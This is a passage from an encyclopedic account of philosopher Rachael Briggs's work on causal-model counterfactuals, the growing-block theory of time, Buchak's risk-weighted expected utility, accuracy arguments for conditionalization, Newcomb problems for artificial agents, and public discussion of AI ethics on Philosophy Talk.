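To check the first line, one replaces X = S with X = 1, and then S = C with S = 0. X shoots without a signal and the prisoner dies, so the line is true. The second line is also true. To check the conclusion, one returns to the original equations and replaces only S = C with S = 0. Neither executioner shoots and the prisoner lives, so the conclusion is false. Setting X to 1 changed no event, since X already had that value, but it removed X's dependence on the captain.

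Modus ponens fails here only because the consequent is itself a conditional. Briggs compared the result to a counterexample by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which a fisherman has caught something that is almost certainly a fish, and otherwise a frog. If it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. It is probably a fish, but one should not conclude that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because an animal with lungs would more likely be a frog.

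One response to Briggs's result, Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, keeps modus ponens by changing what an intervention is. Vandenburgh leaves the equations alone and changes only the inputs from outside the model, such as the court's decision. If X has already shot, no change is needed, so the argument's first premise is false, as is its conclusion. This removes the counterexample, but the premise sounds true to anyone who takes it to mean that X shoots whatever the captain does. In the simple model, Vandenburgh's method also makes it true that if X were to shoot, the captain would have signalled.

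Stern (2021), in *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, was more willing to accept Briggs's verdict. Briggs's result seems to imply that the actual world is sometimes not among the worlds nearest to itself, which Stern considered absurd. He avoided this implication and made intervention compatible with nearness by revising McGee's theory, in which one evaluates a conditional inside another while keeping the first supposition in place. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, offered another response to the counterexample and argued that theories based strictly on interventions have their own limits.

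Evidence about how people use language is also a problem for part of Briggs's account. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* reports a finding by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion that "if A or B" and "if not both A and B" antecedents behave differently. Briggs's rules make "X or Y did not shoot" and "X and Y did not both shoot" exactly equivalent, so they should behave alike.

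Briggs proved that eleven axioms and two rules of inference capture all the valid reasoning in their extended language, for models without causal loops. The first eight axioms resemble ones that Halpern published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2000. Briggs added the last three, which deal with complex antecedents and consequents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal-model theories as closer than similarity theories to work on counterfactuals in psychology and artificial intelligence. Other researchers have since combined Briggs's version with probabilistic causal models.

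### Truths about a future that does not exist

Briggs's papers with Graeme Forbes are about the growing-block view of time, which the philosopher C. D. Broad put forward in 1923. On this view, only the past and present exist, and time passes as new events come into existence. The view explains why the past seems fixed and the future open, but if nothing in the future exists, it is unclear what makes a prediction true. For example, astronomers knew years ahead that there would be a lunar eclipse on January 21, 2019.

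Briggs and Forbes (2012), in *The Real Truth About the Unreal Future*, answered with timelines, which are abstract series of complete descriptions, one for each moment. One timeline describes everything that exists so far, and others continue it in ways that the laws of nature allow. These continuations are only descriptions, so using them does not commit anyone to the existence of future things. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true if every full continuation includes the battle, as when the fleets are already on a collision course that nobody can stop. It is false if none does, as when there are no ships and no time to build any. If only some do, it is neither true nor false.

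Briggs and Forbes then compared three logics for sentences built from such predictions. Suppose a lottery is certain to have a winner tomorrow, but nothing yet settles who. Under a theory adapted from Richmond Thomason, a sentence is true if it is true on every full continuation. "There is someone in particular who will win" then counts as true, even though it suggests that the lottery is fixed. Jan Łukasiewicz's logic avoids this, but it gives even "if there will be a battle, there will be a battle" no truth value while the battle is undecided. Briggs and Forbes preferred a version of intuitionist logic, which makes that conditional true without implying that the lottery is fixed. But in this logic, "either there will be a battle or it is not the case that there will be" is not always true.

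A critic could keep ordinary logic by saying that every prediction is already true or false, even if nothing in the world makes it so. Briggs and Forbes called such truths spooky. They also argued that their view does better than its rivals. Storrs McCall held that all possible futures exist as branches, which vanish as time passes, and that the present is where the branching begins. On his view, if events were fully determined for the next five minutes, there would be no branching, and time would have to skip to the end of that period. John MacFarlane held that the truth of a prediction depends on when one assesses it, so Monday's forecast of a battle is undecided on Monday but true on Tuesday, once the battle has begun. Briggs and Forbes got the same result from the growth of the block, because the timeline that describes reality is longer on Tuesday.

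Craig Bourne and David Braddon-Mitchell raised a different objection. If the past is real, Marie Curie is there in 1903, believing that she is in the present. How does anyone know that they are not in her position? As Miller describes the worry in *The New Growing Block Theory*, there are far more past locations than present ones, so a person is more likely to be in the past. Briggs and Forbes replied that Curie had this belief in 1903 but does not have it now, because she is dead and the dead have no beliefs. This explains how we should describe Curie, but it doesn't obviously give people a way to find out whether they are in the present or the past.

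In 2017 the two authors connected the growing block with Humean Supervenience. Briggs and Forbes (2017), in *The Growing-Block*, argued that at least one of the two views is false. They granted that there is no direct logical contradiction between them. The conflict depends on three further premises:

- There are substantial truths about the future.
- Something in the world makes them true.
- If that something is not in the future, there are irreducible necessary connections between separate things.

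The argument for the last premise uses the eclipse. Suppose that past and present things make it true that the eclipse will happen. A future without the eclipse is still possible on its own, since an accident to the moon could have prevented it, and the actual past is possible too. But the two are not possible together, because that past makes the eclipse prediction true. The past therefore rules out a future that shares no part with it, which is the sort of connection Humeans reject.

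One response is that the eclipse prediction is not yet true, only highly probable. Briggs and Forbes answered that believing something means believing it is true. If the claim is instead that the eclipse has a high objective chance, that is also a claim about the future, and something must make it true.

A Humean might say that laws do this. Lewis held that the laws are the generalisations in the best summary of the facts, one that balances simplicity against how much it covers. Most Humeans believe that the future exists, so their summary includes it. On the growing block, the summary can include only past and present facts, which place no limit on what comes next. Briggs and Forbes called such laws "toothless". They cannot support predictions, and since they may change as the block grows, an explanation of a past eclipse that holds today may fail tomorrow. The two-toss world has the same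 difficulty. After one head, the proportion of heads so far is 1, so a Humean who uses frequencies would give heads a chance of 1. But the next toss could still land tails, which would change the chance to one half.

Briggs and Forbes considered two other ways to avoid necessary connections. The philosopher Ulrich Meyer suggested that a truth about the future needs nothing to make it true now, as long as something *will* make it true. Briggs and Forbes replied that this leaves the truth unexplained in the meantime, and that Humeans in particular should not accept facts that point beyond what exists. The second way uses Briggs and Forbes's own timelines to explain which futures the laws allow. But timelines in which water flows uphill are the same sort of abstract description, so something else must separate the futures that could really happen from the rest, and that brings back the necessary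 connections.

The argument does not settle which view to give up. Briggs and Forbes (2018) later defended the growing block in *The future, and what might have been* against the charge that it cannot accommodate laws, chances, dispositions and counterfactuals.

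## Risk, changing one's mind and artificial agents, 2014 to 2026

In April 2014, Briggs gave one talk on whether a rational person may avoid risk in a way that expected utility theory rules out, and another on why rationality requires people to revise their credences by conditionalization. Both talks became papers, and Briggs wrote the one on conditionalization with Richard Pettigrew. Both papers are partly about how well a person's choices or beliefs at different times must fit together.

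### The sure-thing principle and the price of giving it up

In a 2013 book, the philosopher Lara Buchak added a third factor to utilities and credences, an attitude to risk. Two people can agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, yet one of them may reasonably care more about the worst that could happen. On Buchak's theory, one orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and calculates its risk-weighted expected utility:

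REU(A) = u1 + r(P2) × (u2 − u1) + r(P3) × (u3 − u2) + …

Here u1 is the utility of the worst outcome, u2 is the utility of the second worst, and P2 is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better. The person is sure of at least u1, and the function r determines how much weight each possible improvement gets, given its probability. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4, so the person is cautious.

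The theory's best-known application is to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose three prizes, Bad, OK and Good, have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Chances | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | OK for certain | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1% Bad, 89% OK, 10% Good | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 89% Bad, 11% OK | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 90% Bad, 10% Good | 0.20 | 0.02 |

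For L2, the risk-weighted figure is 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3, as does anyone with these utilities and this risk function. Expected utility theory cannot allow both preferences, whatever the utilities are. Each gamble can be treated as a draw from the same 100 tickets. On 89 of them, L1 and L2 both pay OK, while L3 and L4 both pay Bad. On the other 11, L1 and L3 pay OK, while L2 and L4 pay Good on ten tickets and Bad on one. Under expected utility theory, the 89 tickets make no difference to either choice, and the comparison on the other 11 is the same in both.

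The reasoning relies on the sure-thing principle: if you prefer one option to another whether or not E holds, you should prefer it without knowing whether E holds. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) used a version that applies more directly to the tickets. If two options have the same outcomes when E holds, your preference between them should be the one you would have if you learned that E does not hold. Buchak rejects the principle and holds that a gamble's value depends on the whole spread of its outcomes, so the 89 tickets can matter even when they pay the same under both options.

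Briggs set out the drawbacks of this in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, written for a symposium on the book. The paper compares Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, with Rhoda, who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². The gamble on the 11 tickets is worth 1.82 to Eulalie whatever the other tickets yield, so she can work out that figure once and use it in any larger decision. Rhoda can't do this, because the gamble's value to her depends on the other 89 tickets. If they yield OK, she would swap the gamble for a sure 0.95 on the 11 tickets, but if they yield Bad, she would want 1.65.

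Briggs thought that this made the theory hard to use. Real decisions have too many possible outcomes to consider one by one, so people group them and put a value on each group. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain the preservative E212. Not buying it has a utility of 0, and buying it has these:

| | Topping with E212 | Topping without E212 | No topping |
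|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

Eulalie can average the cursed outcomes, average the others and then combine the two results. Briggs argued that Rhoda can't, because the value she gives to the cursed outcomes depends on what might happen if the yogurt is not cursed.

Buchak replied in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this is true of only some groupings. Suppose the six outcomes are equally likely. Rhoda's weight for the worst is 1 − (5/6)², or 11/36, and her weights for the rest, from worst to best, are 9/36, 7/36, 5/36, 3/36 and 1/36. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the cursed outcomes take the first three weights and contribute −32.4 to the total. That figure would stay the same if an uncursed yogurt without a topping became a little more or less appealing. Grouping by topping fails, however. The two outcomes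 without a topping contribute −10. If the cursed yogurt with E212 improved from −50 to −40, the cursed yogurt without a topping, at −45, would become the worst outcome and take the largest weight. The two outcomes without a topping would then contribute −12.5, although neither had changed.

Buchak conceded that Rhoda has a harder time simplifying than Eulalie, but thought the restriction sensible, since a buyer should first consider whether the yogurt is cursed. This works well for yogurt, but in a less familiar decision, a person would need to know how the outcomes rank across the groups before knowing whether the grouping was safe, and grouping was meant to save some of that work. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raised a related difficulty in *No escape from Allais*. They argued that Buchak's theory applies only to fully detailed decisions, and that there it struggles to produce the preferences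 that made the Allais puzzle famous.

Briggs's other objection is about choices over time. Suppose Rhoda must choose between L1 and L2. Someone offers to tell her first whether her ticket is one of the 89, and to add a bonus of 0.005 to her winnings if she listens. She knows that if she hears it is one of the other 11, she will choose L2, because a 10-in-11 chance of Good will then be worth 1.65 to her, against 1 for OK. Listening therefore amounts to taking L2 with the bonus, which she now values at 0.9951. She values L1 at 1, so she refuses to listen and takes L1. Yet she would have been better off, whatever her ticket was, if she had listened, collected the bonus and still chosen L1.

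Buchak agreed that it is irrational to pass up a better plan that is available, but denied that this one is available to Rhoda. She cannot choose at any single time both to listen and to take L1 afterwards. Buchak compared Rhoda before the news and Rhoda after it to two people, each of whom does the best she can given what the other will do. Another pair of choices would have been better for both, but that is bad luck, and neither is irrational. Someone unconvinced by the comparison can say instead that Rhoda should make a plan at the start and stick to it, in which case she listens, takes L1 and keeps the bonus.

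Briggs did not dispute that people who stick to their plans escape the problem. In 2009, Briggs had also rejected the comparison of a person's earlier and later selves to two strangers. The objection therefore counts mainly against people who accept Buchak's theory, expect their later selves to act on whatever they then prefer, and still hold a person responsible for how the whole sequence turns out. Buchak accepted that nobody can hold all three views. In the 2015 review, Briggs saw advantages and drawbacks on both sides, and suggested that Buchak's theory might supplement expected utility theory instead of replacing it, with different ideals of rationality for different circumstances.

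### An argument from accuracy for conditionalization

Buchak's challenge also affects the usual accuracy argument for conditionalization. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that a person who wants accurate credences should expect to do best by planning to conditionalize. But people who reject expected utility theory have no reason to judge a plan by its expected accuracy. Nor is it inconsistent to make a bad bet, such as buying a lottery ticket, because the bet might win.

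In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018, in print 2020), Pettigrew and Briggs looked for a stronger argument that did not use expected values. They assessed a person's present credences together with their plan for changing them, and showed that if the plan is not to conditionalize, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate however the world turns out.

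Suppose there are three possible worlds, and a person with a credence of one third in each will soon learn whether world 3 is actual. If it is not, they plan to move to credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, although conditionalization would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If it is, they will become certain of it. The table gives the Brier penalty before the news plus the penalty after it.

| Credences and plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
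|---|---|---|---|
| One third each, then 0.8, 0.2 and 0 | 0.747 | 1.947 | 0.667 |
| 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37, then conditionalize | 0.740 | 1.826 | 0.617 |
| One third each, then conditionalize | 1.167 | 1.167 | 0.667 |

In world 1, for example, the original credences have a penalty of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667, and the later ones add 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The second row, which changes both the starting credences and the plan, has a lower total than the first in every world. The third row does not, because in world 1 the person's move towards 0.8 would have lowered the penalty.

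For this reason, the theorem shows that the person's credences and plan do not fit together, but not which of them is at fault. Pettigrew and Briggs compared the case to that of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them to a friend at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying the tickets would have been cheaper, but that does not make it wrong to sell them, since the person may simply have changed their mind. Similarly, the argument does not establish that someone who had certain credences yesterday and has since learned E must now hold yesterday's credences given E, because they might have come to think that yesterday's credences were mistaken.

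The theorem needs several assumptions. The person must know in advance that they will learn one true proposition from a set of mutually exclusive ones, and nothing else. The penalty for a set of credences must be the sum of the penalties for the separate propositions. Each separate penalty must depend only on the credence in that proposition and on whether it is true, and must vary smoothly with the credence. (The table counts only the three worlds. Counting every proposition about them doubles each figure.) The penalty must also lead anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability to expect them to be more accurate than any alternative, as the Brier score does. Finally, one must add the earlier and later penalties together, although either can count for more.

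The main objection is to adding the penalties together. A sceptic may say that rationality requires only that someone be consistent at each time, so a poor total does not make them irrational. Pettigrew and Briggs answered that accuracy is good at any time, so it is better to have more of it over a lifetime. They admitted that they did not know how to settle the dispute with a determined sceptic. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance*, a later paper on the theorem, offers a partial reply in a footnote. A person holds their credences and their plan at the same time, so the sum combines two attitudes held at once. On that reading, the sceptic has to explain why someone's present beliefs and plans need not fit together, which is harder to defend.

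Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had said that nothing improves on probabilistic credences with a plan to conditionalize. Suppose someone has a credence of 0 in world 1 and plans to become certain of world 2 if they learn that world 1 is actual. This absurd plan counts as conditionalizing, because the formula places no limits on what to do after learning something with a credence of 0. Planning to become certain of world 1 instead would be more accurate in world 1 and equally accurate elsewhere. The mistake affected the conclusion, because Pettigrew and Briggs ruled out a plan only if some better alternative could not itself be improved on. Nielsen repaired the argument by proving that there is always such an alternative, namely a plan to conditionalize that also involves becoming certain of whatever one learns.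 The problem does not arise in the example with three worlds, because no evidence there has a credence of 0.

The accuracy argument assumes that evidence is always true, as does Briggs's 2009 defense of the betting argument. The philosopher Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments all share this assumption, and Pettigrew (2020) showed how to extend the accuracy argument to people who may become certain of something false.

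### How common are Newcomb problems?

In July 2017 Briggs spoke at a workshop in Cambridge on decision theory and artificial intelligence. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, describe the workshop as the first in a series meant to bring the two fields together. Joseph Halpern, whose axioms for counterfactuals Briggs had extended, also spoke.

In the talk "Real-Life Newcomb Problems?", according to the abstract in MCMP, CFI and CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Briggs argued that cases where causal and evidential decision theory disagree are rare, and that such cases can often be handled by changing some other part of the problem's description, without deciding between the theories. The tickle defense in Briggs's 2010 paper does this by adding a noticeable desire to the description of a medical case.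 Briggs gave the talk again in San Diego and Princeton over the following year, but their 2024 curriculum vitae lists no published version.

The abstract does not mention artificial agents, but there are reasons to think that they would meet such cases more often than people do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an older argument for this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They imagined a program playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither copy's move affects the other's, so a program that follows CDT gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

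Soares and Fallenstein replied to the objection that agents seldom meet exact copies of themselves by arguing that a close match is enough. If the other player makes the same move 90% of the time, a follower of EDT values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A similar match could arise without copying, because programmers who know how an agent works might predict its moves about as accurately.

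EDT does badly in another of their examples. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its code knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict whether the program would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not. The message explains all this. Once it arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one, so a program that follows EDT pays. Because there is almost certainly no scandal, such a program usually receives the message and pays, losing about $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average. Soares and Fallenstein presented this as a case where defending EDT by appeal to self-knowledge,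 as the tickle defense does, does not help.

These invented examples show that copying a program, or reading its code, is enough to create such a choice, but not how often real software faces one. Briggs's second suggestion, changing the description, works better. If the person choosing is the designer who writes the code for both copies, the code causes both moves, and CDT and EDT agree that the copies should cooperate. But this does not settle what a program should do if it can reconsider once it is running.

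At the same workshop, Ramana Kumar presented work with Daniel Kokotajlo that separated the question of what the norms of good reasoning about means and ends are from the question of which decision procedures people should install in AI systems, in institutions and, if possible, in themselves. Kumar thought that CDT and EDT were the most popular answers to the first question and clearly bad answers to the second. Briggs's claim that the theories rarely disagree bears on both questions, but it is less reassuring about the second if designers intend to run many copies of the same program. At the next workshop, in Munich, Johannes Treutlein was scheduled to speak on how the theory of Newcomb-like problems differs between humans and machines (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2018).

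### Teaching and broadcasting about AI

Briggs's 2024 curriculum vitae lists no publication on the risks of AI. In spring 2020 they taught an undergraduate course at Stanford, "Computers, Ethics, and Society", with Keith Winstein. Most of what they have said in public about AI comes from *Philosophy Talk*, where they often test an idea by putting it to a guest as a question. Since Briggs became co-host, the programme has broadcast episodes on the ethics of algorithms (2021) and the social lives of robots (2024), both listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Tagged Episodes*.

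Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, was the guest on Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022). Bryson opposed making robots legal persons because manufacturers could then escape liability by building products too complex to predict. Briggs agreed that this was a good reason not to give legal personhood to a robot that is not a moral person, because the people responsible for its malfunctions should not "get off the hook". The argument leaves open what to do about a robot that is a moral person, and Briggs asked how anyone could tell whether a robot is one. Bryson doubted that any single feature, such as consciousness, would settle the question.

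Briggs then suggested thinking of a device as an extension of its user, as a phone extends a person's ability to find information and contact people. But they said devices sometimes serve the manufacturer's values instead, as when social media rewards people for spending time on it at the expense of the rest of their lives. Designers may also assume a white, middle-class, able-bodied user. Briggs asked whether such a device is part of the user or of the designer. Bryson said it can simultaneously express the values of the user, the company and the government that regulates it.

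Briggs saw no harm in people feeling empathy for machines, as long as they know that they are suspending disbelief. Briggs compared this to pretend relationships with dolls and fans' one-sided relationships with podcasters. Bryson agreed, and objected only when companies deceive people into such empathy.

Briggs returned to deception in December 2025, on Philosophy Talk's *The Examined Year*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that AI had made faked videos cheaper but had not created the problem. Briggs mentioned the photographs of girls with fairies that were faked about a century ago with very little technology. Someone who knows that there are no fairies, and that photographs can lie, is less likely to fall for them. Briggs asked how listeners could learn to spot false claims about AI in the same way. Narayanan recommended starting in elementary school, and said he let his own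 young children use chatbots and social media with a parent present so that they could talk about which answers to believe.
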